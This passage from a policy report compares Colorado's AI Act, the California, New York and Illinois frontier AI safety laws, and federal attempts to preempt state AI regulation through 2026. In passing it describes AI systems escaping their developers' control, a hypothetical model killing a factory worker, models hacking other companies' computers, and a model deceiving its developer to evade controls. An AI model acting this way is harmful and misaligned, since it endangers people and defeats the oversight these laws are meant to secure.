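The courts disagreed and asked for $673,957 and 7.6 full-time staff in the first year, mostly for the probation service. Their estimate assumed that the Act covered any work done by a computer instead of a person. That reading is hard to defend, since the Act defined AI as a system that "infers" how to produce its outputs. But the courts did have one real concern about the probation service's software, which gave each person a risk score.

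By August 2025 the estimates were much higher. The state's technology office put its costs at $5.4 million a year, the courts at $839,000 and the agency that licenses professions at $141,000, about $6.4 million in total. In the first version of the HB 25B-1009 note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff attributed these costs to the 2024 Act, not to the bill that would have narrowed it. The technology office assumed it would have to review all of the state's computer systems to see which ones the Act covered. Much of that work would be done only once, so $5.4 million every year looks high. The agencies would also have received the money, so they had little reason to estimate low.

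The zero estimate had also become outdated. Within a year of the Act's passage, suppliers had added generative AI to office software the state already used, so systems clearly outside the Act in 2024 might have fallen within it by 2025.

A larger figure, $7.1 million a year, is the estimated cost of the disclosure law that Rodriguez proposed in August 2025, not of the 2024 Act. The first version of Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) estimated that the proposal would affect at least 19 state systems and require the state to give each person a list of 20 personal characteristics behind a decision. In the probation service alone, about 71,000 people a year would have received such disclosures. The note estimated that a tenth of them would challenge the results and that handling these challenges, at 90 minutes each, would occupy six full-time staff.

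All these estimates cover only public budgets and leave out the private employers, lenders and landlords who would have borne much of the Act's cost.

### Costs that Colorado did incur

Actual spending was far below the estimates. The courts asked for seven positions in 2025 and received half a position, at a cost of about $55,600 for a full year. The technology office spent staff time listing the state's AI systems and assessing their risks, without dedicated funding.

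The political cost is easier to see. According to Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, legislators returned to the AI Act in the 2025 session, the special session and the 2026 session, and convened several task forces. The special session also dealt with the state budget, so only part of its cost is due to the Act.

As in the EU, companies that prepared on time lost the most. An employer that followed its lawyers' advice in April 2026 might have set up a risk programme and carried out an impact assessment that the state no longer required three weeks later. Some of that work is still useful, because the new Act also requires notices and human review, and an employer that found bias in its own software had a reason to fix it anyway. The litigation probably cost little by comparison, because the judge suspended the case about two weeks after xAI filed it.

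The delays also hurt people who face automated decisions. The original Act would have given them notices, explanations and appeals from February 2026. Under the new Act, they wait until January 2027 for weaker versions.

### Timing, drafting or pressure

Bad timing explains some of this. Four weeks was too short to settle what the Act covered, and the legislature gave the attorney general no money to enforce it. But the Act was less premature than its repeal suggests. Discrimination in hiring and lending was a familiar harm, and the Act could rely on existing risk management frameworks, whereas the EU had to wait for new standards. Companies also had more than 20 months to prepare for the original start date.

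Broad drafting is a better explanation. When the courts, the technology office and the legislature's analysts read the same definition and reach such different conclusions, a small company has little chance of getting it right. Yet the legislature mostly cut back the duties rather than narrowing the definition, and unclear wording is not a reason to drop a duty to check for discrimination. The 2026 Act covers technology that uses "computation" on personal data to produce a score or recommendation, with a list of exceptions. That wording could include the rule-based software that the analysts had considered outside the 2024 Act.

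The remaining explanation is lobbying pressure. Business groups opposed the Act before Polis signed it and kept asking for changes afterwards. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also lists the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group, among those seeking amendments. But the final result, which replaced prevention with disclosure, is much closer to what business wanted.

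Federal pressure probably affected the timing of the replacement bill more than its content. The bill appeared a week after the Justice Department joined the suit, but the legislative session was also about to end and the 30 June deadline was close. In August 2025, four months before the executive order and eight months before xAI sued, Rodriguez had already proposed a law based on disclosure, correction of data and shared liability.

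A lack of coordination between states explains very little of the trouble with Colorado's Act. The Act was among the first of its kind, and the trouble arose within Colorado over the Act's own text. Since October 2026, according to Mills, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in certain layoff notices whether AI played a part. Employers can comply with both that rule and Colorado's law. If Congress had passed the 2024 Act word for word, companies in all fifty states would have had to work out what it covered.

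## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and the three laws apply to nearly the same few companies. They are a better test than Colorado's Act of whether separate state laws interfere with one another. Law firms disagree about this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) as an emerging patchwork.

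### SB 1047 and the veto

The first attempt was California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million to train, as well as versions of them fine-tuned at a cost of at least $10 million. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the targeted models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

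The bill would have required developers to set up a safety programme before training, be able to shut a model down completely, report incidents within 72 hours and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have placed duties on outside auditors and required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

The shutdown duty was one of the bill's most controversial parts. A company that has released a model's weights cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers, so developers of open models feared they could never comply. The final text limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, but this did not satisfy many opponents. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. The EU's legislators never considered compulsory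 shutdown or duties on computing providers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether people used a model in high-risk settings. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and also applies regardless of how people use a model. The main difference is that SB 53 drops the earlier bill's requirement for a shutdown capability, its ban on releasing dangerous models and its duties on computing providers.

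In the year between the two bills, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts, who recommended transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers in June 2025. Legislators based SB 53 largely on their advice, and the state Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The year also gave companies more time to lobby. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions during the legislative process.

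### Three laws from one template

SB 53 became the model for the other two laws. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, having already agreed with legislators to change it. She complained of its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

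The rewritten Act borrows most of its wording from SB 53. It no longer bans the release of high-risk models or requires independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests the changes could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar, with the prominent exception of the audits Illinois requires.

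All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later training. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

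Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model on release, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. This section takes the differences between the laws from their texts, in the entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA's database of AI laws, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

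| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Ownership filing 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Describes the developer's approach | Describes "in detail" how the developer handles each risk topic | Describes the developer's approach |
| Report of a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
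| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership filing and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 does not specify a start date, so it took effect on California's default date. Illinois sets no separate date for incident reports, so reporting probably begins on 1 January 2027 under that state's default rule.

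The Illinois auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report.

The audit checks whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require, not whether the framework is strict enough. A framework that commits a company to little is easy to follow, and the company can weaken it at any time if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Even so, a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework.

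### Agreement on methods, disagreement on scope

CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier models: SB 1047, the three state laws, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine expect developers to write a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, and publish at least part of the framework.

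CSIS attributes this agreement to the fact that many of the same people and companies took part in each process. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code. CSIS also suggests that SB 53 had a lock-in effect, because other states moved towards its text after it passed. Informal coordination like this is much faster than a treaty, but it also lets one state's compromises spread to the others.

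The frameworks differ much more in which models and harms they cover. The EU's compute threshold is lower than those in the American laws. The EU also expects developers to consider harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, while the American laws focus on mass casualties and very large losses.

Some details of the comparison do not match the statutes, perhaps because CSIS worked partly from earlier drafts. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day reporting deadline, but the Act allows 72 hours. It puts the start of SB 53 in January 2027, a year too late. It says auditors in Illinois could face penalties, but the Act's fines for audit failures apply only to large developers. It also treats SB 53 as covering only companies with revenue of at least $500 million, although smaller frontier developers have some duties too.

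CSIS's count of covered models is probably incomplete. Using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, CSIS found only three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. It is unlikely that these three are the only ones, because the state laws would then apply only to xAI and OpenAI, and not to Anthropic or Google. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so an outside count includes only models whose compute can be reasonably estimated. A developer's legal duties depend on the compute it actually used, which it knows better than Epoch AI does.

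### One incident, four regimes

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer loses control of a frontier model, which interferes with machinery in a factory and kills a worker. The company learns of this at noon on day 0. A loss of control that causes death is a critical safety incident in all three states, and the death is a serious incident under the EU's code. The reporting deadlines depend on what else is happening.

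| Regime | The danger is over | People are still in imminent danger | The danger is over, but critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Day 3 | Day 1 | Day 3 |
| Illinois | Day 3 | Day 1 | Day 3 |
| California | Day 15 | Day 1 | Day 15 |
| EU Code of Practice | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 2 |
| Earliest deadline | Day 3 | Day 1 | Day 2 |

If the danger is over, New York and Illinois have the earliest deadlines, and a company that reports everywhere by noon on day 3 satisfies all four regimes. If people are still in danger, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, and then send its ordinary reports to the state regulators. If the incident has also seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, the EU's two-day deadline comes before the ordinary state deadlines.

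The reporting period also starts at slightly different times. In California it starts at the discovery of the incident, and in Illinois when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened. New York's law mentions both that reasonable belief and the company's own determination that an incident has happened. A cautious company will start counting when it first has a reasonable belief.

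The extra reports should be quick to write. All three states ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short, plain description, so a company can send nearly the same page to each of them and correct it later. Fritz and Giardini worry that paperwork will distract staff from fixing a fault. That worry is partly justified on the first day, but most of the time pressure comes from the short deadlines and would remain with only one regulator.

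The states have also prepared for a federal system. California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state rule, although New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of compliance with its whole Act, but only if the federal rules require comparable independent audits.

None of the three laws accepts compliance with EU rules in the same way. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have treated developers as compliant if they agreed to follow the EU's safety and security requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. It would also have limited their liability for critical harms, which goes well beyond avoiding duplicate paperwork.

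### A model below the American threshold

A company with revenue of $400 million might train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold, so the model falls in the EU's upper tier. It is only half the compute needed to count as a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, so the company has no duties under those states' frontier laws for this model.

| Training compute | Company's revenue | EU AI Act | Three state laws |
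|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $400 million | Upper tier | Not covered |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $10 billion | Upper tier | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $400 million | Upper tier | Basic duties |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $600 million | Upper tier | Full duties |

If the company uses another 6 × 10^25 FLOP to improve the first model, the model's total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the basic duties under the state laws apply. The full duties also apply if the company belongs to a group with combined revenue above $500 million. Higher revenue alone does not bring the model under the laws, because revenue matters only once a company has trained a frontier model.

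Small frontier developers, which have only the basic duties, must publish facts about their models and report critical incidents. But all three laws reserve their main civil penalties for large frontier developers, so a company with revenue of $400 million that hid an incident would be breaking the law but would not face those fines. For small developers, this makes the most important reporting duties closer to voluntary commitments than to binding rules. They could still face a lawsuit in California for punishing a whistleblower.

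### Duplicate, stricter or contradictory

The three states mostly require the same things. A large developer can publish a single framework on its website, send the same summaries of internal risks to three regulators and describe each new model in one document. New York and Illinois also require nearly the same information about a company's owners, so the company can mostly copy the second filing from the first.

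Where the rules differ, one is stricter, and a company can follow that one everywhere. New York requires more detail in the framework, so a framework written for New York should satisfy California and Illinois too. The 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15 days. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, and a company can give its New York staff the same protection. Only Illinois requires an audit and machine-readable risk summaries. The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm.

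The texts of the three laws do not clearly contradict one another. A conflict could arise if one state ordered a company to publish something that another state, or the federal government, required it to keep secret. All three laws reduce this risk by letting companies redact information to comply with any federal or state law. New York's regulator can add reporting and publication requirements, so a conflict may appear later, but only if redaction could not resolve it.

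Davis Wright Tremaine's description of a national standard is therefore more accurate for companies deciding how to behave. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes nearly every major developer. In practice, the strictest state's rule on each subject applies to the whole industry. This makes compliance simpler but has a political cost, because voters in the other 47 states had no say in laws that affect the products they use.

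### What two more states cost

The laws include no estimate of what companies will spend, so any figure depends on assumptions. One example is a developer with revenue just above $500 million that already complies with California's law. If each additional state requires $100,000 of legal advice and half the time of a specialist who costs $300,000 a year, the developer would spend $250,000 per state.

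New York and Illinois also make large developers fund the regulator. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such charge. If each regulator costs $5 million a year and ten developers split the cost equally, each developer pays $500,000 a year to each regulator. An audit for Illinois might cost another $1 million.

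| Extra yearly cost | New York | Illinois | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and legal advice | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Share of the regulator's costs | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Audit | None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $750,000 | $1,750,000 | $2,500,000 |

The total is 0.5% of revenue for the smallest company with full duties, and 0.025% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. Having separate laws accounts for only about $1 million of the total, or 0.2% of the smallest company's revenue, because one national law with the same audit and one regulator would still cost $1.5 million more than California's law alone. If the audit cost $5 million, the total would rise to $6.5 million, but the cost of having separate laws would stay the same.

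If all 49 other states passed New York's law and each charged the same fee, a large developer would pay about $37 million more a year. That is more than 7% of revenue for the smallest developer the law counts as large, but under 0.4% for the company with $10 billion in revenue. The warning about a patchwork is therefore a reasonable forecast, even though three similar laws cost little. The states could avoid much of the extra cost by sharing a regulator.

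None of the three laws makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model, so the opportunity cost should also be low. A developer can publish its transparency report on the day of release. Much of the required work was already common. According to the California and New York statutes, the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks.

The penalties are small compared with these companies' resources. A developer that skipped the Illinois audit could be fined at most $1 million the first time, which is what the audit might cost. The EU's maximum fine for a company with turnover of $10 billion is 300 times as high. Bad publicity may be a stronger reason than the fines to obey the state laws.

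### Incidents and enforcement so far

California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 in the eleven months after it took effect. The duties under New York's law and the audits under Illinois's had not started by then. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many developers have filed one. California's first annual summary of these reports, due from January 2027, will leave out company names.

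SB 53's narrow definition of a critical incident has already caused a dispute. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considers the narrower law a mistake. Under SB 53, a model could break into another company's computers and do $100 million of damage without causing a critical incident, as long as nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its own developer. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws have the same gap.

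This is an unusual disadvantage of coordination. If the three states had written separate definitions, companies would have had more to read, but one of the laws might have covered the case. Each legislature now has to amend its own law, and the laws will differ while some states have done so and others have not.

There is no public evidence that SB 53 has prevented a catastrophe, and a year would be too short to expect any. Its more realistic benefit is that companies must publish what they test for, which at least lets outsiders see what is missing. CSIS cites an assessment in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and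 abroad.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A fixed compute threshold becomes too broad as large training runs become common. Crowell cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Anderljung and Korinek cite an estimate that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year. If that continues, the largest runs in January 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, will use about 25 times as much compute as the largest runs did when Newsom signed SB 53. By then, a model just above the threshold may be far behind the frontier.

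Because of the revenue test, a small company with an ordinary model might have to publish some basic facts but would not have to write a framework or hire an auditor. The test does not help with a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, because the state laws do not cover such a model, whatever its developer's revenue. An earlier version of New York's bill would have covered cheap models made by distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) but not those made in other ways, and legislators removed the provision.

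California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check. Only the legislature can change the threshold. New York's and Illinois's regulators can recommend changes in their annual reports, which start in 2028 and 2029. The states could easily end up with three different thresholds. A developer would then need to track all three, and its duties would begin at the lowest, though the thresholds would not contradict each other.

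An earlier draft of SB 53 contained a weaker version of the European Commission's power to add models below the threshold, but legislators removed it. The attorney general would have told the legislature if smaller developers were creating catastrophic risks, but could not have applied the bill to them without a new law.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would apply the law to a whole company once it spends enough on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. A regulator would look at how the company manages security, testing and internal use across all of its models, without having to decide whether each new model meets a legal threshold.

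A test based on company spending suits the way frontier developers work. A developer may train many experimental models, combine several in one product and use its best model internally for months before releasing it, and compute figures for a single model capture little of this. Spending is also a good sign of which companies can afford to comply. A spending test covers a well-funded start-up with no product to sell, whereas the states' revenue test would place it in the lighter tier even if it had billions of dollars and the most powerful model in the world.

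A spending trigger would miss a company that builds something dangerous on a small budget, perhaps by copying a published method. The threshold would also need updating as costs change, and accountants could argue about what counts as AI research. But spending changes less abruptly than the compute needed for a given ability, so a spending threshold should last longer than a compute threshold. A rule to cover small companies could require every developer to test for specific dangerous capabilities.

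The state laws partly follow this approach. They use a company's revenue to decide how much it must do, and their frameworks cover how companies manage internal use as well as released models. But they apply only if the company has a model above 10^26 FLOP. Replacing that condition with a spending test would be a modest change to the text.

### Independent verifiers

California's SB 813 would instead have the state approve private organisations with technical expertise to check whether developers had taken adequate precautions. An early version offered some protection in lawsuits to developers that passed these checks. The organisations could change their tests as models change, so legislators would not have to guess which measurements will matter. CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut have enacted versions of this approach.

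Verification of this kind could judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, which the Illinois audit does not do. It could also help with coordination. If several states accepted the same verifier's report, a developer would pay for one examination instead of several, much as a product approved in one EU country can be sold in the others.

If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, they will prefer lenient ones, and verifiers that want customers may lower their standards. Even with private verifiers, the state would need officials with enough expertise to notice this and withdraw approval. There may also be too few good verifiers. CSIS warns that legal duties on evaluators could discourage independent researchers from doing the work, although the Illinois law reduces this risk by fining only the developer.

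California may soon move away from the template that the other states copied. In December 2026 legislators introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27, which is far more aggressive. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis that supports both bills, explains that SB 27 would limit how much compute companies devote to AI research and could let the government cap how fast capabilities grow. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a proposal to station independent auditors inside frontier companies. Such rules would be stricter than New York's and Illinois's laws without contradicting them. But a cap on research would cost developers far more than filing a second incident report, and would give them a reason to move that research out of California.

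## The attempt to override state AI laws from Washington

Between May 2025 and July 2026, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI. Congress passed none of their proposals, and by December 2026 the three main frontier AI bills in Washington all left states free to go further than federal law. The delay in passing a federal law may have come from a backlash against early state bills such as SB 1047, or from the attempts to override the states without offering anything in return.

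### What a patchwork would cost

Supporters of preemption say that a company cannot reasonably follow fifty sets of rules for one product. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, President Trump warned of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would be especially hard on start-ups. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put the phrase "Regulatory Interstate Chaos" in the full name of a bill, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who led the preemption effort in the House, wants to give developers "clear rules of the road".

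Dollar estimates of this problem mostly come from research on privacy law. In 2022 the think tank ITIF estimated that California's privacy law would cost $78 billion a year, with businesses outside California bearing $32 billion of that. It also estimated that if every state passed such a law, the cost to out-of-state businesses would be $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years.

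That figure is a poor guide to the cost of frontier laws, because a privacy law covers a huge number of ordinary businesses. If 49 more states copied New York's frontier law and its fees, each large developer might pay about $37 million more a year, on the rough assumptions used earlier for state law costs. For ten developers that is $370 million, less than 0.4% of ITIF's lower estimate. The privacy figures are a better guide to the cost of laws on hiring or lending, which cover many more companies than frontier laws do.

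### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models or automated decisions for ten years. The moratorium would have blocked both Colorado's Act and any state law on frontier AI, and the bill contained no federal rules to replace them. The bill passed by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

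Republicans used a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee therefore tied the moratorium to a federal broadband grant programme. A state that wanted the money would have had to comply with the moratorium.

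Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, then negotiated a five-year version with Blackburn. She abandoned the deal, saying Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own protections. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, supporters of preemption had nothing to gain by voting for a moratorium that would fail anyway, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Blackburn's later bill also aims to end the patchwork of state laws, but it would require AI developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. She seems to have objected to the moratorium because it put nothing in place of the state laws.

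California and New York had no frontier law in force at the time, and state legislators were already retreating from liability, the approach that had caused the most trouble. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several state bills had moved towards transparency instead, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

### Executive Order 14365

Republican leaders next tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that Congress left it out, although the final law contained rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

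Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot override state law on his own, because preemption requires an act of Congress or an agency using powers that Congress has given it. The order instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them, which revived the funding condition that the Senate had dropped five months earlier.

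The order set no federal rules to take the place of state laws. It asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, and White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill was not to override state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or state governments' own purchases of AI.

States kept legislating. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July. The task force intervened in a case against Colorado, but the case was suspended with no ruling on the law. Companies had to prepare for state laws that the federal government said might be invalid, so the order probably added to the uncertainty it had cited as a problem.

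### The March recommendations

On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state laws that placed undue burdens on AI, and bar states from regulating model development or punishing developers for other people's crimes. Existing agencies would oversee AI in their own sectors, and Congress would create no new federal rulemaking body. The plan included protections for children but offered very little to replace state rules on catastrophic risk.

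A few weeks later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed many officials. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" in what the administration said and did, after months of dismissing national security concerns and mainly trying to preempt state safety laws. The shift made it easier for Republicans in Congress to propose binding federal duties.

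### A bill with something in return

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the 269-page draft required audits of the leading developers twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois.

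The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the laws in California and New York. The draft was narrower in that it counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, so a well-funded start-up with no product to sell would have been exempt. But its definition of a "critical safety incident" did not require actual harm, so it might have covered some of the hacking incidents that California's law misses. Unlike the state laws, it did not cover cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

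In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concludes that this could have displaced the frontier laws of all three states. The draft would have spared generally applicable laws and rules on AI after deployment, such as those on companion chatbots.

The override therefore targeted the laws where a patchwork costs least. It would have freed a handful of large developers from three very similar statutes, while leaving thousands of ordinary businesses to face different state rules on how they use AI. A better argument for overriding state frontier laws is that one state should not set safety policy for models that people use everywhere. But that argument is about who should decide, and has little to do with start-ups' compliance costs.

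Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it "net-negative as written". Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call. Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

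The freeze's three-year maximum is a long time in AI. If training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, the largest training runs at the end of the freeze would use about 74 times as much as those at the start. States could not have responded to anything they learned during that time, and Congress might not have either.

### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

In July 2026, while Obernolte and Trahan revised their draft, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed the kind of policy statement that Trump's order had requested. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. Under the order's theory, a state law that makes a company alter a model's truthful outputs forces it to deceive people, so federal law overrides the state law. The order cited Colorado's 2024 Act as an example, claiming that the Act's ban on algorithmic discrimination might make models produce false results.

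The theory would be strongest against a law that required a chatbot to state something untrue, but it fits Colorado's Act poorly. An employer that checks whether its software rejects too many qualified women is testing a prediction, and correcting a bad prediction does not deceive anyone. Colorado had also voted to replace the Act two months earlier. A policy statement does not bind the courts, so a company that relied on it to ignore a state law would be taking a considerable risk. The FTC offered no new protection in place of the laws it questioned, and its theory barely applies to frontier laws, which mostly require disclosure.

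### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It defined a frontier model by the same compute threshold as the states (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Developers' duties grew with their size and included public documentation of models, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

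The override was narrower than in June. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that praised the bill, says it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. States would generally have kept authority over how people deploy and use AI. The bill also went further than any state law by letting the government suspend a model's development or deployment.

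In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still objects to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers at frontier companies.

| Attempt | State laws it targeted | What it offered instead |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Almost all laws regulating AI, for ten years | Nothing |
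| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | "Onerous" AI laws, through lawsuits and funding | Nothing immediate; a request for a federal law |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and other undue burdens | Oversight by existing agencies; protections for children |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |
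| FTC statement, July 2026 | Laws said to require deceptive outputs | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on frontier audits, incident reports and risk disclosures | National rules on the same subjects; power to suspend a model |

### Stalled talks and a coalition letter

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

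In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report, describes a plan to make developers design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of an unsafe model, and the company could have challenged the decision in court. The plan would also have overridden state AI laws, but the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

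In a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), 20 organisations asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that let states add stronger rules. They cited that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents, and whistleblowers' accounts, as proof that voluntary transparency was not enough. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, also signed.

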